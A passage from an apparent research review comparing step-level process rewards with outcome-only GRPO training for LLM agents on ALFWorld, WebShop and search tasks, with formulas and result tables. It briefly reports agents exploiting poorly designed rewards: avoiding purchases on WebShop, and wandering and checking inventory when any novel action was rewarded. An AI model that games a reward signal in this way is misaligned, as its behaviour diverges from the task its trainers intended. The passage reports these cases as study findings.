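where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and w is a weight. Suppose μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.20. Going to a new place in the room, such as a cabinet, with a score of 0.48 earns a credit of +1.65, while an action that does nothing and scores 0.06 earns −0.45. This works even if all eight attempts fail.

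On WebShop, the same formula taught the agent to avoid buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. Within three updates of a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts. Fan and colleagues then compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, which removed the problem.

The table shows success rates in percent. GiGPO and GraphGPO are versions of GRPO that already give step-level credit, but they compute it from outcomes alone, by comparing what happened after different attempts passed through the same state.

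| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM scores 23.7 points higher than plain GRPO in familiar rooms, 29.2 higher in new rooms and 13.1 higher on WebShop. But GiGPO, which uses no step judge, scores 20.0 points higher than GRPO in familiar rooms, and adding DM-PRM to GiGPO or GraphGPO gains only 2 to 7 points. Most of DM-PRM's gain over GRPO therefore comes from assigning credit to individual steps, which can also be done from outcomes alone when different attempts pass through the same states.

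On ALFWorld, GRPO's agents wandered for longer, so its runs took more time and over 50% more actions. Scoring the steps for the process rewards cost less than $20 per run, so a lack of computing doesn't explain GRPO's worse results. The WebShop comparison is less fair to GRPO, which ran with its published settings, whereas the researchers used preliminary tests to choose the process reward's question wording, weight and way of comparing actions. About 91% of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training. On the goals that didn't, the gain over GRPO was 7.8 points, based on one run of each method.

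The judge answers one yes-or-no question, but it is also told whether the attempt succeeded, and the question lists what counts as a useful action, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched. Its scores don't simply repeat the outcome, which explained only 7% of their variation, compared with 39% for the kind of action.

The process reward in this experiment helped only when it judged whether an action was useful. When Fan and colleagues instead rewarded any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11.4% of attempts in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.

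### Search and retrieval agents

Agents that look things up face the same difficulty, since one bad search can ruin everything after it. But most are still trained with a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, according to *KnowGPO* (2026).

*PRO-Step* has the policy build a tree of possible searches and reasoning steps. It then trains the policy to prefer the better of two alternative next steps, instead of updating it with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 34.5% exact matches on five question sets, while Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, averaged 32.0%. Without the PRM to judge steps, the same tree method reached 32.7%, so the PRM added 1.8 points.

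Most of PRO-Step's lead over Search-R1 comes from one question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 9.2 points higher. The version without the PRM was already 6.5 points ahead there. PRO-Step trained on only 5,000 questions, against about 170,000 for Search-R1, but it explored many branches for each one, so the number of questions is a poor measure of the compute used.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) does without a judge. Its agent, FactAgent, writes down facts from the pages it finds, and software groups together facts that mean the same. The value of a fact depends on how often attempts containing it succeed:

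$$V = \frac{S + \varepsilon}{N + 2\varepsilon} - \bar{p}$$

N is the number of attempts that found the fact, S is how many of those succeeded, p̄ is the success rate of the whole group, and ε keeps small samples from giving extreme values. If half the group's attempts succeed, and three of the four that found a fact succeed, the fact's value with ε = 1 is 4/6 − 1/2, or about +0.17. The search that led to the fact shares the credit.

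When every attempt fails, S and p̄ are zero, and the formula gives every fact a positive value, with the rarest facts getting the highest values. These values come entirely from ε and don't reflect which facts were useful. Like GiGPO, the method can redistribute credit that outcomes provide but can't replace missing outcomes.

FactAgent, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, averaged 51.2% exact matches on seven question sets, 3.2 points above the best competing method. Part of this gain may come from its list of facts, which also saves the agent from rereading its whole search history. *EG-GRPO* (2026) likewise credits steps according to the evidence they find, without human step labels or a trained reward model.

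Process rewards should help more in longer searches, but these have been tested less. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that two earlier step-reward methods for search agents, PPR and SmartSearch, were never evaluated on questions like those in BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions can take dozens of searches.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that tested step rewards against training without them. The last column gives the change in percentage points.

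| Study | Policy size | Length of task | Success before training | Source of step scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, price puzzle | 0.6 to 3 billion | 5 to 14 equations | under 1% of answerable questions | judge, rules or uncertainty | no benefit |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | mostly 2 to 8 steps | 33% | reference calculations | +10.0 |
| *PRO-Step* | 7 billion | a few searches | 24% with one fixed search | trained PRM | +1.8 |
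| Fan and colleagues, ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | up to 50 actions | 8% | general decision model | +23.7 over GRPO, +4.9 over GiGPO |
| Fan and colleagues, WebShop | 1.5 billion | up to 15 actions | 4% | general decision model | +13.1 over GRPO, +3.5 over GiGPO |

The best and worst results in these studies both come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so model size doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Size may still limit what the results imply for leading models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and a policy that strong can answer much harder questions correctly, so outcome rewards are useful on those questions too.

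Step rewards are more valuable when success is rare, but only if failed attempts contain steps worth reinforcing. This was true on ALFWorld, where about a fifth of the actions in first-round groups where every attempt failed reached a new location or opened or handled an object. The simulation returns "Nothing happens" after a useless action, which makes many steps easy to judge. Steps in the price puzzle are harder to judge because the judge has to follow a chain of equations and pick out the relevant ones, and a wrong value early on makes everything that depends on it wrong.

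The choice of baseline probably explains more of the spread in gains than any of these factors. GRPO gives every action in a 50-action attempt the same credit, so almost any sensible step signal has room to improve on it. When the baseline already assigns step-level credit, the gains on agent tasks fall to a few points. Gains are similarly small in mathematics, where VeriGate and VPPO used a PRM and improved on GRPO by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The PRM may be biased or badly calibrated, as Agrawal and colleagues warn of learned graders in general.

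Whether step rewards help or hurt can also depend on how a design uses the scores. In the ablations of interleaved reasoning and CX-Mind, adding step rewards unconditionally did worse than using none, while adding them only under certain conditions did better. The deductive reasoning study doesn't report trying such conditions, and DeepSeek's published reasons don't mention them, so neither result rules out a conditional design.
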